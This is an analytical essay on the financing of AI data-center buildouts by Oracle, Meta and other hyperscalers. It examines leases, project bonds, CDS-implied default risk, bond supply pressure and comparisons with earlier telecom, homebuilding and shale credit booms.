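Oracle is still a long way from running out of money. At the end of August it had about $125 billion of notes and other borrowings, of which only $7.6 billion was due within a year. Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*, puts its cash at $36.4 billion. Oracle also raised $19.9 billion from shareholders that quarter. In June it said that customers had agreed to prepay for or supply $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts, which reduces the amount it has to raise.

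The more realistic danger is that Oracle will need outside money year after year and that investors will eventually stop providing it on terms the company can accept. In June Oracle expected to sell no more debt in 2026, but by early November Moody's was rating a proposed $10 billion of new notes. In September the finance chief, Hilary Maxson, declined to say when free cash flow would turn positive.

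### Leases that have not begun

The leverage ratios also exclude promises to pay rent. Under American accounting rules, a company puts a lease on its balance sheet when it gains the use of the property. Until then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts, even if the contract is already binding. Axios cites an estimate by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the major hyperscalers have about $1.65 trillion of "hidden debts", many of them leases. "Hidden" is too strong a word for commitments that a company discloses in its filings, but they don't appear in reported debt.

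Oracle's additional lease commitments grew from about $100 billion in August 2025 to $248 billion three months later, CreditSights found. These leases would start by fiscal 2028 and run for 15 to 19 years, according to the filing that TechRadar quotes. By the end of August 2026 the total had reached $288 billion, more than twice the company's borrowings.

Adding the full $288 billion in rent to Oracle's debt would exaggerate the burden, because much of it is due in the 2030s and 2040s. If Oracle pays it evenly over 17 years, the bill is about $17 billion a year. Discounted at 6%, those payments are worth about $177 billion today. The data centers will also bring in revenue, which a fair leverage ratio would include. Still, $17 billion is more than half the cash Oracle's operations produced in fiscal 2026.

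Oracle's leases may also outlast its AI contracts. S&P's comment about the third to fifth years of those contracts suggests some of them last around five years, while the leases run for 15 years or more. If OpenAI paid late or left, Oracle would still owe rent and would have to find another customer for the computing power. Microsoft or Alphabet could more easily use spare data centers in their own large businesses, and could absorb the rent if they didn't.

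### Hyperion and the bonds of a single project

A company can also have someone else borrow for it. Meta did this for Hyperion, a cluster of data centers in Louisiana designed to draw about 2 gigawatts. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital put in about $3 billion and took 80% of the project, and Meta kept the rest. A holding company called Beignet Investor then sold $27 billion of bonds, according to *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, 李's article on the rising price of Meta's financing. Meta rents the data centers, and its rent pays the bondholders. The $27 billion doesn't appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet.

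By itself, Beignet would be a very risky borrower, with about $3 of its owners' money for every $27 it owes. The bonds are investment grade because Meta has promised to pay. If Meta doesn't renew the lease or ends it early, a residual value guarantee obliges it to make up a shortfall in the project's value. That payment is meant to cover the bondholders' interest and principal.

In July 2026 Meta used nearly the same design for a data center in El Paso, Texas. An S&P analyst called the deal almost a copy of Hyperion, so its terms are a good guide to how such bonds work. According to 赵's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, the bonds mature in 2048, and Meta's rent backs them for 20 years, starting in 2028. Meta can leave every four years but must pay heavily to do so. It also has to cover construction costs above 105% of the original budget.

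Compared with a bond that Meta issues itself, a project bond has several weaknesses:

- The borrower is the holding company. Bondholders depend on the rent and the guarantee and have no general claim on the profits of Facebook and Instagram.
- The El Paso bonds have no direct pledge of the buildings or equipment.
- If a serious accident delays the El Paso project by more than 18 months, Meta can end the lease without paying a penalty. The project's lenders could then lose money while Meta paid every cent it owed on its own bonds.

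Rating agencies disagree about how much these differences matter. S&P rated the El Paso bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating, while Fitch and KBRA, a smaller agency, gave them the same AA- as the company. Investors were less generous, demanding a yield 275 basis points above ten-year Treasuries, a spread that Oracle might pay.

The rent Meta will have to pay Beignet also affects owners of Meta's ordinary bonds, because it will come out of the same cash that services Meta's debt. Meta owed roughly $59 billion at the end of 2025, so a leverage ratio of 0.57 implies EBITDA of about $103 billion. Counting Hyperion's $27 billion as Meta's own debt would raise the ratio to about 0.83, a large change for one project, but Meta would still owe less than a year's EBITDA. Off-balance-sheet obligations weaken premise 2 far more for Oracle than for Meta.

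### What the price of default insurance implies

Investors can turn the price of a CDS into an estimate of how often the market expects a company to default. In late October 2026, insurance on Oracle's debt for five years cost 275 basis points, so a seller collected $27.50 a year for every $1,000 of debt. Traders usually assume that bondholders recover 40% after a default, which would cost the seller $600. The seller breaks even on average if the chance of default is 27.50 ÷ 600, or about 4.6% a year. In general:

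implied annual default rate ≈ spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

chance of default within T years ≈ 1 − e^(−annual rate × T)

The second formula gives Oracle about a 20% chance of default over five years. Meta's price of 116 basis points implied a chance of about 1.9% a year, or 9% over five years.

The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumed recovery rate. If Oracle's lenders recovered only 20%, the same price would imply a 16% chance of default over five years, because each default would cost the seller more. If they recovered 60%, it would imply a 29% chance.

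The price of insuring Oracle's debt has risen sharply since October. Duprey gives 377 basis points for November 25, and the price reached a record of about 385 on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. The record came shortly after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. If bondholders would recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, the December 4 price implies a default rate of 6.4% a year and a 27% chance of default within five years. Insurance on the debt of CoreWeave, a smaller data-center company, was at 1,314 basis points in late November, which implied that CoreWeave was more likely than not to default within five years.

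These figures almost certainly overstate the real odds. Companies tend to default in recessions, when insurance sellers are losing money elsewhere, so they charge more than the average loss. They also charge for the difficulty of getting out of a contract in a thin market. And some buyers want protection for reasons that have little to do with the company. A bank that has lent to many data centers, for instance, may buy insurance on Oracle because there is no convenient contract on AI spending as a whole.

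*Bond Prices, Default Probabilities and Risk Premiums* (2005), by the economists John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White, compared the default rates implied by bond prices with the rates at which companies had defaulted. The implied rate was about ten times the historical one for companies rated A, five times for those rated Baa and twice for those rated Ba, the highest tier of junk.

Those averages give only a rough sense of the hyperscalers' default risk. Dividing Meta's implied rate by ten gives about a 1% chance of default over five years. Oracle's December 4 price gives about 6% if Oracle belongs with the Baa companies and 14% if it belongs with the Ba companies. Premise 2 therefore holds comfortably for Meta, but even the lower figure for Oracle is too high for a lender to ignore.

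A single price for the whole group can obscure this difference. Advisor Perspectives says that a basket of CDS on all five companies rose from 115 to 162 basis points in a few months, and that this raised the five-year odds of a default at any of them from 8.6% to 11.8%. That can't be right if it means at least one default, because the price of Oracle's CDS, about 200 basis points at the time, implied a 15% chance that Oracle alone would default. But Lebowitz's main point, that the rise was largely due to Oracle, fits the bond market of August well. The other four companies' spreads had been fairly flat since the start of 2025, and were at or below the average for AA-rated bonds.

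### A cut to junk without a default

Oracle's bonds could fall in value long before a default if the company lost its investment-grade rating and became what investors call a fallen angel. Oracle would still owe the same interest on the same dates, but some of the funds with investment-grade mandates would have to sell its bonds. Junk-bond funds would buy them, though probably only at a lower price, because Oracle would become one of the largest borrowers their market has ever had.

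If those sales widened the spread by another percentage point, an Oracle bond with a duration of 8 would lose about 8% of its price. Funds that had to sell at once couldn't recover the loss by holding the bond to maturity.

One more downgrade by S&P might not trigger this. Bloomberg's widely used US bond index uses the middle rating when S&P, Moody's and Fitch all rate a bond, so Oracle's bonds would stay in the investment-grade index as long as Moody's and Fitch still rated them investment grade. Funds with stricter rules could still have to act after the first cut to junk.

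Investors have also sold some of the bonds ahead of any downgrade. By December 4, Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%, and CDS prices in late November implied a rating deep in junk. Earlier buyers may therefore have already taken much of the loss from a downgrade, and an actual cut could move the price less than in the example.

A downgrade would also make default somewhat more likely. Each extra percentage point of interest on the $42 billion that S&P expects Oracle to need in fiscal 2027 would cost $420 million a year. Oracle could afford that, but the cost would grow every year it had to borrow more. Oracle would also probably lose access to commercial paper, the very short-term debt that large companies sell to cover everyday needs. It had only $1.5 billion of this debt outstanding in May 2026, and it had an unused $10 billion bank credit line, so losing that market would reduce its flexibility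 more than its ability to pay.

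## Whether the bond market can absorb the borrowing

Premise 3 rests on Nate Liddle's view that the market lacks the capacity for the hyperscalers' debt. But a bond market has no fixed capacity, because a sound company can usually find buyers by offering a high enough yield. The question is therefore how far spreads have to widen to attract enough buyers.

### How supply alone lowers a bond's price

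If money moved freely between all kinds of debt, investors would make room for a large new bond by selling a little of everything else, and no single company's bonds would fall much. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*, from the index provider MSCI, notes that many frictions hinder this movement, and that large amounts of borrowing are always likely to have some effect on prices. Four of these frictions matter for the hyperscalers.

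Many funds cap how much they will lend to one company. For example, a $10 billion fund with a 2% cap can't buy more Amazon bonds once it owns $200 million of them, however safe Amazon is. Amazon then has to find investors who own less of its debt. Those investors could have bought the earlier bonds and chose not to, so they will probably want a higher yield.

A fund that has reached its limit on Amazon bonds can sell old ones to make room for new ones. It usually sells them to a dealer, a bank that holds bonds until it finds another buyer. Capital rules and the dealers' own risk limits restrict how much they can hold. If many funds sell Amazon bonds in the same week, dealers accumulate a lot of Amazon's debt and offer lower prices for more of it.

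To sell a large bond quickly, a company often offers a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds do, and the difference is called the new-issue concession. Suppose a company's ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 60 basis points and it sells $25 billion of new ones at 75. The concession costs the company $37.5 million a year. Few investors will accept 60 on the old bonds when they can get 75 on nearly identical ones, so the old bonds' spread moves toward 75 and their price falls. If investors hold $50 billion of the old bonds with a duration of 8, and the spread widens by the full 15 basis points, they lose about $600 million in market value at once.

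A bond index generally gives the most weight to the companies that have borrowed the most, whereas a stock index gives the most weight to those with the highest market value. If the hyperscalers make up 5% of a $7.5 trillion bond index and add $250 billion of debt, their weight rises to about 8%. A $10 billion fund that tracks the index must then raise its holding of their bonds from $500 million to about $800 million, either with new deposits or by selling other companies' bonds.

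These automatic purchases help the hyperscalers sell their debt, but index funds sell other bonds to pay for them, which is one way the pressure can reach other borrowers. Index funds own only part of the market, so the hyperscalers also need active managers to buy much of the debt. Those managers can decline, but one who owns none of the bonds will lag the index if the bonds do well. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* argues that the bonds' weight in the indexes makes them very hard to avoid.

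A wider spread usually persuades companies to borrow less, but John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubts that it will here. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, Queen asks whether a company that expects AI to return 30% to 50% on its investment cares about another 50 or 100 basis points. An extra 100 basis points on $25 billion of debt adds only $250 million a year in interest. If the companies keep borrowing at almost any spread, investors have a reason to wait for a better price, and that makes the next bond sale harder.

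### Reworking Liddle's estimate

Vanjani cites Liddle's estimate that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would add $852 billion of debt if they raised their leverage ratios to 1 by 2030. The technology sector's share of investment-grade debt, counting Amazon and Meta, would rise from 10.5% to about 22%, almost as much as banking's 23%.

These figures imply a market of a particular size. Let M be the value of all investment-grade bonds today, in billions of dollars. If only the four companies add debt, then:

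(0.105M + 852) ÷ (M + 852) = 0.22

This gives an M of about $5.78 trillion. The actual market is larger. Barbuscia put the whole US corporate bond market at $9 trillion in late 2025. That figure probably includes roughly $1.5 trillion of junk bonds, which would leave about $7.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds.

The table shows tech's share under different assumptions, with any growth lasting five years.

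| Market today | Growth of existing debt | Tech's share in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.8 trillion | none | 22% |
| $7.5 trillion | none | 19.6% |
| $7.5 trillion | 4% a year | 18.1% |
| $9 trillion | 4% a year | 17.0% |

The difference may arise because Liddle's percentages include the $852 billion in tech's share but not in the total. Calculated that way, they fit a market of $7.4 trillion, which is close to the real size.

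The correction weakens the estimate, but a rise from 10.5% to 18% would still be very large and would put the share only slightly below banking's 21%. Investors already hold that much bank debt, but it is spread across many banks, while Liddle's $852 billion would come from four companies. Each would borrow an average of $213 billion, or about 2% of the enlarged market, on top of what it already owes. A fund with a 2% limit on each borrower would reach it quickly.

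Nor is $852 billion a ceiling. A leverage ratio of 1 allows more debt whenever EBITDA rises, as Brill expects it to.

### How much the companies have borrowed

The five hyperscalers sold $182.0 billion of senior notes, the ordinary kind of corporate bond, in the United States in 2026 up to October 30, compared with $93.3 billion in 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024. Atkins (2026) reports these totals from PitchBook, a financial data company, in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*.

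The 2026 dollar bonds that Brill lists for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle add up to $158 billion. The list leaves out Microsoft, which sold $25 billion on October 29, its first new bonds since 2017. Including that sale brings the total to $183 billion.

Vanjani's figure for 2025 is higher, at more than $120 billion. Gillum puts it at about $121 billion in *AI's New Frontier*, an article for the brokerage LPL. Both figures exceed PitchBook's total by roughly $27 billion, the amount that Beignet Investor borrowed to build Meta's Hyperion data centers, so they probably include Hyperion's bonds as Meta's own.

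For 2026, the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds, about 8% of all investment-grade issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Most of the gap between this figure and PitchBook's has a simple explanation:

- The Bank's figure is worldwide. Brill counts about $71 billion of bonds that Amazon and Alphabet sold in foreign currencies.
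- The Bank also treats SpaceX as a hyperscaler, as Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, notes. SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds during the year.
- The Bank's figure covers the full year, while PitchBook's stops in October.

The first two items raise PitchBook's $182 billion to $278 billion, and sales in November and December could supply much of the rest.

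The total reported for a bond sale can depend on whether it includes bonds sold abroad. In March, Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds in the United States and €14.5 billion in Europe within a week, which Tracy, of Reuters, described as one sale of roughly $54 billion. Aviva Investors (2026) found that more than a third of the hyperscalers' bonds up to late June were in currencies other than the dollar.

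Broader totals also include chipmakers, data-center developers and junk bonds. The Federal Reserve's measure of debt related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is nearly four times PitchBook's total, but both figures can be right because they cover different sets of debt.

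The early forecasts have held up fairly well. Bank of America's strategists thought borrowing in the sector could reach $950 billion over three years, or about $317 billion a year. The five companies had sold about $253 billion by the end of October, counting Brill's foreign-currency bonds. According to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), Goldman Sachs expects a record $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than its 2026 estimate, which implies about $262 billion for 2026. If Goldman is right about both years, the companies would need to sell about $268 billion in 2028 to reach Bank of America's figure.

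Cambridge Associates' *Should Credit Investors Be Concerned About Rising AI-Related Debt Issuance?* reports that Morgan Stanley forecast $400 billion of bonds in 2026 from hyperscalers and related infrastructure, about ten times the 2024 amount. By late November, EconoTimes put investment-grade AI bonds at about $368 billion. Morgan Stanley also expected total US investment-grade issuance to rise by about 25%, to $2.25 trillion. Sales of all US corporate bonds, including junk, were up 30% through August, at $1.9 trillion. Investors were therefore also absorbing much more debt from other companies.

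These are gross figures, which exaggerate the new money that most borrowers need, because investors can use the repayment from a maturing bond to buy its replacement. The hyperscalers had relatively little old debt to replace, so nearly all of their borrowing is new. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* shows that they supplied only 6% of gross investment-grade issuance in 2025 and 11% in the first seven months of 2026. But AI-related companies as a whole accounted for about 30% of net dollar issuance in 2025, according to Portfolio Adviser's *AI debt issuance is ‘transforming’ the corporate bond market*. The net figure better measures how much extra debt investors have to absorb, though it covers a wider group of companies.

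### Concessions and order books

Investor demand has varied considerably. Quartz reported that when Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025, orders fell by 40% once investors saw the final price, about twice the usual drop. Demand was strong again by February 2026. Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* reported that the five companies sold $45 billion of bonds in the United States in less than two months, and that Alphabet also sold $32 billion in pounds and Swiss francs.

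Demand for AI companies' bonds had weakened by late summer, as investors with cash preferred to lend it elsewhere. Reuters cited analysts at the bank BNY, who wrote that Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete its August sale. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told Reuters that recent bonds from drug companies and insurers, which were borrowing to pay for acquisitions, had needed little or no concession.

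This comparison is stronger evidence for premise 3 than Alphabet's concession alone, because if investors had been short of money, the drug companies and insurers would have had to offer more too. Alphabet also had a better credit rating than most investment-grade borrowers. Queen has seen a more extreme example, in which bonds from AI borrowers rated AA or A traded at yields more typical of BBB or even BB, a junk rating.

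No large hyperscaler sold bonds between Alphabet's $25 billion sale in early August and Microsoft's $25 billion sale at the end of October. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Dagens PS, reports that investors placed $115 billion of orders for Microsoft's bonds, so the banks could cut the initially proposed spread by up to 30 basis points.

Microsoft's sale shows that a hyperscaler could still raise a very large sum, but it is weaker evidence that the other four could. Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson are the only companies with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P, and most funds had plenty of room for Microsoft's debt because the company had sold so little. Order books also overstate demand. Investors often ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, and some withdraw when the banks lower the yield,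 as they did with Amazon. Jack Janasiewicz, a portfolio manager at Natixis, said after the sale that the market was still open, but not for everyone.

Strong demand for new bonds doesn't protect the owners of existing ones. Atkins notes that the spread on Microsoft's bonds due in 2057 widened by about 15 basis points during October. Because the bonds have so long to run, this probably cost holders around 2% of the price.

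### Separating supply from fear of default

Wider spreads could also mean that investors have become more worried about the companies. Torsten Slok, the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said in September that the market was reassessing the hyperscalers' finances. He pointed out that their CDS prices had risen while banks' had stayed steady, although banks borrow more than any other industry.

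The comparison with banks is inconclusive because investors have long held large amounts of bank debt, and their limits and portfolios already allow for it. A sudden change in supply is more likely to move prices than a large supply that investors are used to.

Pimco's analysts found a cleaner test, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) published in August. Amazon and Alphabet have sold bonds in both dollars and euros. A default would hurt both groups of lenders, so fear of default should widen spreads in both markets by similar amounts. But supply differed greatly. Net new debt from the hyperscalers in 2026 had reached $120 billion in the dollar index and only €22 billion in the euro index, and the companies made up nearly 5% of the dollar index and 1.2% of the euro index.

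The dollar bonds did worse, and in early August the gap was close to its widest in months. Pimco attributes the gap mainly to investors' fatigue with the supply of dollar bonds. European and American investors may also have different tastes, and the comparison can't measure any fear that widened both spreads equally. But the gap is good evidence that supply was lowering the price of the dollar bonds, which is the main claim of premise 3.

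Portfolio managers gave Reuters a similar explanation. They wanted more yield because the borrowing was large and unpredictable, not because they feared default. Colby Stilson, who runs fixed income at Brown Advisory, cited the coming supply of bonds and the difficulty of seeing what return the companies will earn on their investment. The two worries are connected, because a company that earns less from its data centers will need to borrow more.

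### The effect on the rest of the market

By the end of November 2026, AI bonds had not devoured the credit markets, though the title of Vanjani's column suggests they could. Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s (in basis points) and wrote that the supply had not affected the broader market. Earlier in the year, Cambridge Associates had found spreads in the lowest quarter of their historical range.

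The average spread can barely move, though, even when investors who own a lot of hyperscaler debt take sizable losses. If the hyperscalers make up 5% of an index and their spreads widen by 40 basis points while all others stay the same, the index spread widens by only 2 basis points. In its August analysis, Pimco calculated the dollar index's spread with and without the five companies and found that a gap had opened since January. It also measured the share of the market whose spreads had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index within two months. That share had recently reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025, while the equivalent measure for euro bonds had barely changed.

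This evidence suggests that the borrowing has lowered the prices of the hyperscalers' own bonds and those of some other AI companies, but has not noticeably widened spreads elsewhere. It may even have helped other borrowers, since investors who avoid AI debt need other bonds to buy. Spreads might have been narrower without the AI borrowing, but a general shortage of buyers would have forced the drug companies and insurers to pay more than they did.

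The bond market faced a harder test in November, when the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10% but investment-grade spreads widened by only 11 basis points, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The weakest junk borrowers fared much worse. On December 3, after shares had begun to recover, MarketWatch's *Stocks are bouncing* (2026) reported that credit investors still had doubts about AI.

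The supply of new bonds could also hurt bondholders by raising Treasury yields. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that AI investment may be pushing up global real interest rates by increasing the demand for capital. But this would be interest-rate risk, which affects other companies' bonds too.

As the hyperscalers' share of the bond market grows, it will be harder to keep their troubles from affecting the rest of the market. In *Economics and markets*, a commentary for the fund company Vanguard, Baynes (2026) warns that broad bond funds are gradually becoming a larger bet on AI. Many investors own those funds to balance their stocks, which also depend on AI. Baynes still considers most of the hyperscalers very strong borrowers and thinks Treasuries can continue to protect investors when stocks fall.

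High yields have made the debt easier to sell. The average yield on US investment-grade corporate bonds was 5.91% on October 20, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). Brill says yields were near the 80th percentile of their ten-year range, which attracts investors who care more about total income than about the spread. Most of that yield comes from Treasuries. If Treasury yields fell before the companies sold the $420 billion that Goldman expects in 2027, owners of existing bonds would gain at first, but some income-focused investors might lose interest in buying more. If they did, the companies would have to offer wider spreads to attract other buyers.

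## What happened to bondholders in earlier borrowing booms

So far the supply of new bonds has only lowered some prices, but many lenders lost most of their money in the telecom, homebuilding and energy booms that Vanjani cites as warnings.

Robert Cohen warns investors only to be "on alert" when a sector goes from very small to very large. Vanjani goes further, writing that large sector increases "have led to big trouble in the past". Both statements are about growth, so the three cases support them only if growth caused the losses.

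### Telecom companies

Telecom companies took on about $1 trillion of debt to build huge networks after governments opened the industry to competition in the 1990s, according to Bond Vigilantes' *How severe is the current energy sector default cycle?* (2016), an article by a fund manager at M&G. By the end of 2000, media and telecom companies made up about 35% of the high-yield bond index, ETF Trends (2015) reports.

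Most of these borrowers had junk ratings, and some had little revenue, let alone profit. RCR Wireless' *'Blueprint and a Prayer' Deals Make Up Much of High-Yield Debt Market*, a 1998 article, describes a credit analyst's early warning about the quality of new junk bonds. Communications companies were already selling more of them than any other industry.

The losses began when customers turned out to need far less capacity than the companies had built. At the peak, around the start of 2002, more than 35% of junk-rated telecom companies were defaulting. Altman and Bana (2003) calculated in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* that communications companies accounted for more than 52% of the junk-bond debt that defaulted in 2002. Lenders to those companies recovered an average of 16.6 cents on the dollar, compared with Moody's historical average of 38.4 cents for senior unsecured bonds.

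WorldCom, the largest of the failures, had been an investment-grade company. Its rating fell from A- to BBB and then, in May 2002, to junk. Within two months it had defaulted on about $30 billion of bonds, which were then worth 12 to 14 cents on the dollar. Altman and Bana think it went bankrupt because it lost credibility and could no longer refinance its debt. They add that its finances had looked like those of a junk borrower long before the downgrades.

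WorldCom's case is relevant to Oracle's lenders because Oracle also depends on raising new money. But WorldCom hid its condition from lenders by falsifying its earnings, whereas Oracle's lenders are worried about numbers Oracle publishes.

### Homebuilders

Homebuilders fit Cohen's description poorly. They never made up close to a third of the junk-bond market, and most of the debt behind the housing boom was mortgages. Ambrose (2009) explains in *The Homebuilding Industry* that builders had traditionally been small local firms that borrowed from nearby banks. Some of the national companies that bought them paid for their growth with bonds.

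At the end of 2006, eleven of the builders were losing cash, according to *U.S. Homebuilders May Break Loan Covenants, File Bankruptcy As Soon As '08*. Pulte, Centex and Toll Brothers were rated investment grade, and the other eight were rated junk.

Falling demand for houses set off the losses. GlobalCapital's *Homebuilders Bonds Take a Beating* describes a builder whose orders fell by 41% in the first half of 2006. Defaults came later. Mazuma Partners (2011) reposted figures showing an 18% default rate in the year to August 2009 among junk-rated homebuilders and forest-products companies, which the rating agencies' statistics combine.

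Figures for what the builders' lenders recovered as a group are scarce, but the failure of TOUSA shows how unsecured bondholders could fall behind newer lenders in the order of repayment. The American Bankruptcy Institute recounts that the company had sold more than $1 billion of unsecured bonds to grow quickly. In July 2007 it took out $500 million of new loans, mainly to settle with an affiliate's lenders. The new loans were secured on the assets of subsidiaries that had guaranteed the bonds, so the new lenders ranked ahead of the bondholders. TOUSA filed for bankruptcy six months later, and its creditors spent years in court trying to undo the deal.

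The stronger homebuilders generally lost their investment-grade ratings but survived. Moody's cut D.R. Horton to junk in December 2007 (Calculated Risk, 2007, *Moody's Cuts D.R. Horton to Junk*). Horton kept paying its lenders. Lennar still had junk ratings in 2012, when it obtained a new $410 million credit line, according to American Banker's *Banks Re-Establish Credit Lines with Home Builders*.

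### Shale oil and gas

Energy is the most useful of the three cases because the sector grew in both the safe and the risky parts of the bond market at once. *Oil and debt* (2015), an article in the BIS's quarterly review, reports that energy companies made up about 15% of both the investment-grade and the high-yield US bond indexes, up from less than 10% five years earlier.

Large US oil companies owed about as much relative to their assets as they had before the boom. But at the other US producers, including many small shale companies, debt had almost doubled on average relative to assets, and many of these producers were spending far more on drilling than they earned from oil.

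Oil had cost about $100 a barrel for four years before its price began to fall in mid-2014. The spread on high-yield energy bonds rose from 330 basis points that June to more than 800 by February 2015. Fitch Ratings' *US HY Default Rate Forecast at 3%; Energy to 3% in 2017* (2016) gives a default rate of 18.8% for high-yield energy companies in the year to November 2016. The average since 2001 is just over 5% a year, according to Fitch figures that S&P Global cites.

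Bondholders recovered even less in oil and gas than in telecoms. Moody's studied 15 producers that went bankrupt in 2015 and found that owners of their high-yield bonds got back 6 cents on the dollar, compared with 30 cents in earlier years, as ABI's *Oil Bankruptcies Leave Lenders with “Catastrophic” Recovery Rate, According to Moody’s* reports.

The same fall in the oil price had very different results for investment-grade producers. Fitch Ratings (2016) reported that it had mostly cut their ratings by a single notch, put them on negative outlook, or both. Many of these producers had protected their lenders by cutting investment and dividends, selling assets and issuing shares.

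Energy's share had risen by a similar amount in both indexes, so rapid growth can't explain this difference. The companies' finances before the crash explain it much better. Vanjani writes about energy's growing share of speculative-grade debt, but the hyperscalers borrow in the investment-grade market, where the same boom ended without a wave of defaults.

### What research finds about credit booms

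Three chosen cases can't show how often rapid borrowing ends badly. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, studied the question with decades of data on US companies. Their main measure compares the companies that borrow the most in a given year with those that borrow the least:

borrower-quality gap = average default risk of the heaviest borrowers − average default risk of the lightest borrowers

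The heaviest borrowers are the fifth of companies whose debt grew most relative to their assets. Greenwood and Hanson estimated each company's default risk with a version of Merton's model and ranked it from 1 to 10. They calculated the gap for 1962 to 2008. Their second measure, which goes back to 1926, was the share of new corporate bonds rated junk. They tested whether either measure predicted how corporate bonds performed against Treasuries of similar maturity.

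Bonds did badly after years in which weak companies had borrowed heavily. When the gap widened by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary change, high-yield bonds returned 4.5 percentage points less relative to Treasuries over the next year. The same regressions imply shortfalls of about 2.5 points for BBB bonds and 1.1 points for AAA bonds. Borrower quality predicted returns better than the total amount of borrowing did. Strong companies may borrow more because they have good projects, but weak companies can usually borrow a lot only when lenders have become too generous.

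Neither measure tracks the growth of a single sector, so the study doesn't directly test Cohen's warning. But it suggests that investors should look at who is borrowing as well as how much. Four of the five hyperscalers are among the safest companies in the market, so their borrowing is a different signal from the telecom start-ups' borrowing.

The measures could also miss trouble in AI debt. The quality gap weights every company equally, so Amazon affects it no more than a small manufacturer does. The junk share is weighted by dollars, so large sales of safe bonds lower it. If companies sell $2 trillion of bonds, of which $300 billion are junk, the share is 15%. Adding $250 billion of hyperscaler bonds lowers it to 13.3%, even if lenders are just as careless with weak borrowers as before. Investors worried about an AI credit boom would learn more from the terms that smaller data-center companies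 can get.

López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek (2017), in *Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle*, studied how such periods affect the economy, using US data from 1929 to 2015. They first used the level of spreads and the junk share to predict how much spreads would change two years later. Narrow spreads and a high junk share, which they read as signs of optimistic lenders, tended to precede wider spreads. They then used the predicted change to forecast economic growth and unemployment.

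A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of their optimism measure was followed by a cumulative decline of about 3.2 percentage points in growth per person over two years. Unemployment rose by nearly 1.5 points. The Great Depression strongly affects these estimates. For 1952 to 2015, growth fell by 1.2 points and unemployment rose by 0.8 points.

This study also covers the whole credit market. Spreads were narrow by historical standards in early 2026, but that would have been a warning about corporate bonds in general, including the bank bonds that Vanjani's sources preferred. López-Salido and colleagues discuss an explanation closer to premise 4, in which optimism leads some industries to build too much and the excess capacity causes the downturn. They acknowledge that their main results can't rule it out.

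### Booms that did not end in default

Vanjani's cases all ended badly, and she presumably chose them for that reason. A fair test of premise 4 would also include the sectors that borrowed heavily and repaid their debts.

One earlier borrowing boom was in technology. Apple had no bonds outstanding before April 2013, and within five years it owed more than $100 billion. Microsoft also sold very large bonds in 2016 and 2017. Drug and healthcare companies borrowed tens of billions of dollars at a time for acquisitions, including $40 billion that CVS raised in 2018 to buy the insurer Aetna. None of these companies defaulted.

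Apple used much of the money it borrowed to pay dividends and buy back shares, so we can learn little from its case about the danger of building too much. The investment-grade oil companies are a better comparison because they had invested in an industry that did produce too much.

Defaults can also rise in a sector without a borrowing boom. At the end of 2016, Fitch expected online competition to raise the default rate among junk-rated retailers from 1% to about 9%, although retailers made up only 4% of its index. Rapid growth in borrowing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a wave of defaults, but it is still a reason to check whether lenders have lowered their standards, roughly as Cohen recommends.

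### How the hyperscalers compare with the failed borrowers

Anders Persson of Nuveen, who analyzed technology bonds during the dot-com boom, told Gerut that most issuers then had no free cash flow and some had no revenue. A leverage ratio based on EBITDA is meaningless for such companies. The four stronger hyperscalers each had debt equal to less than seven months of EBITDA in January 2026 and are rated far above junk.

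Companies with such ratings seldom default soon afterward. Even in 2008, only 0.41% of investment-grade companies defaulted, according to domain-b's *Years Of Heady Growth Usher In Corporate Casualties, Default Study Says*. Ratings are less reassuring to someone lending for 30 years. Altman and Bana found that 39% of the bond issues that defaulted in 2002 had been investment grade when issued.

Income from other businesses is a more durable advantage. A shale producer had little to sell except oil and gas, and a new fiber company had only its network. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta will still sell advertising and Amazon will still run its stores. Persson's point about free cash flow has weakened since March because Alphabet's has turned negative, but the older businesses still bring in income. Oracle has a profitable software business too, but it is small relative to Oracle's AI commitments.

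The assets are less reassuring. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt data center for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment. The building and power supply may last for decades, but the chips will be out of date much sooner. If the chips last six years, a company that sells a 30-year bond to equip a data center will have to replace them four times before it repays the bond.

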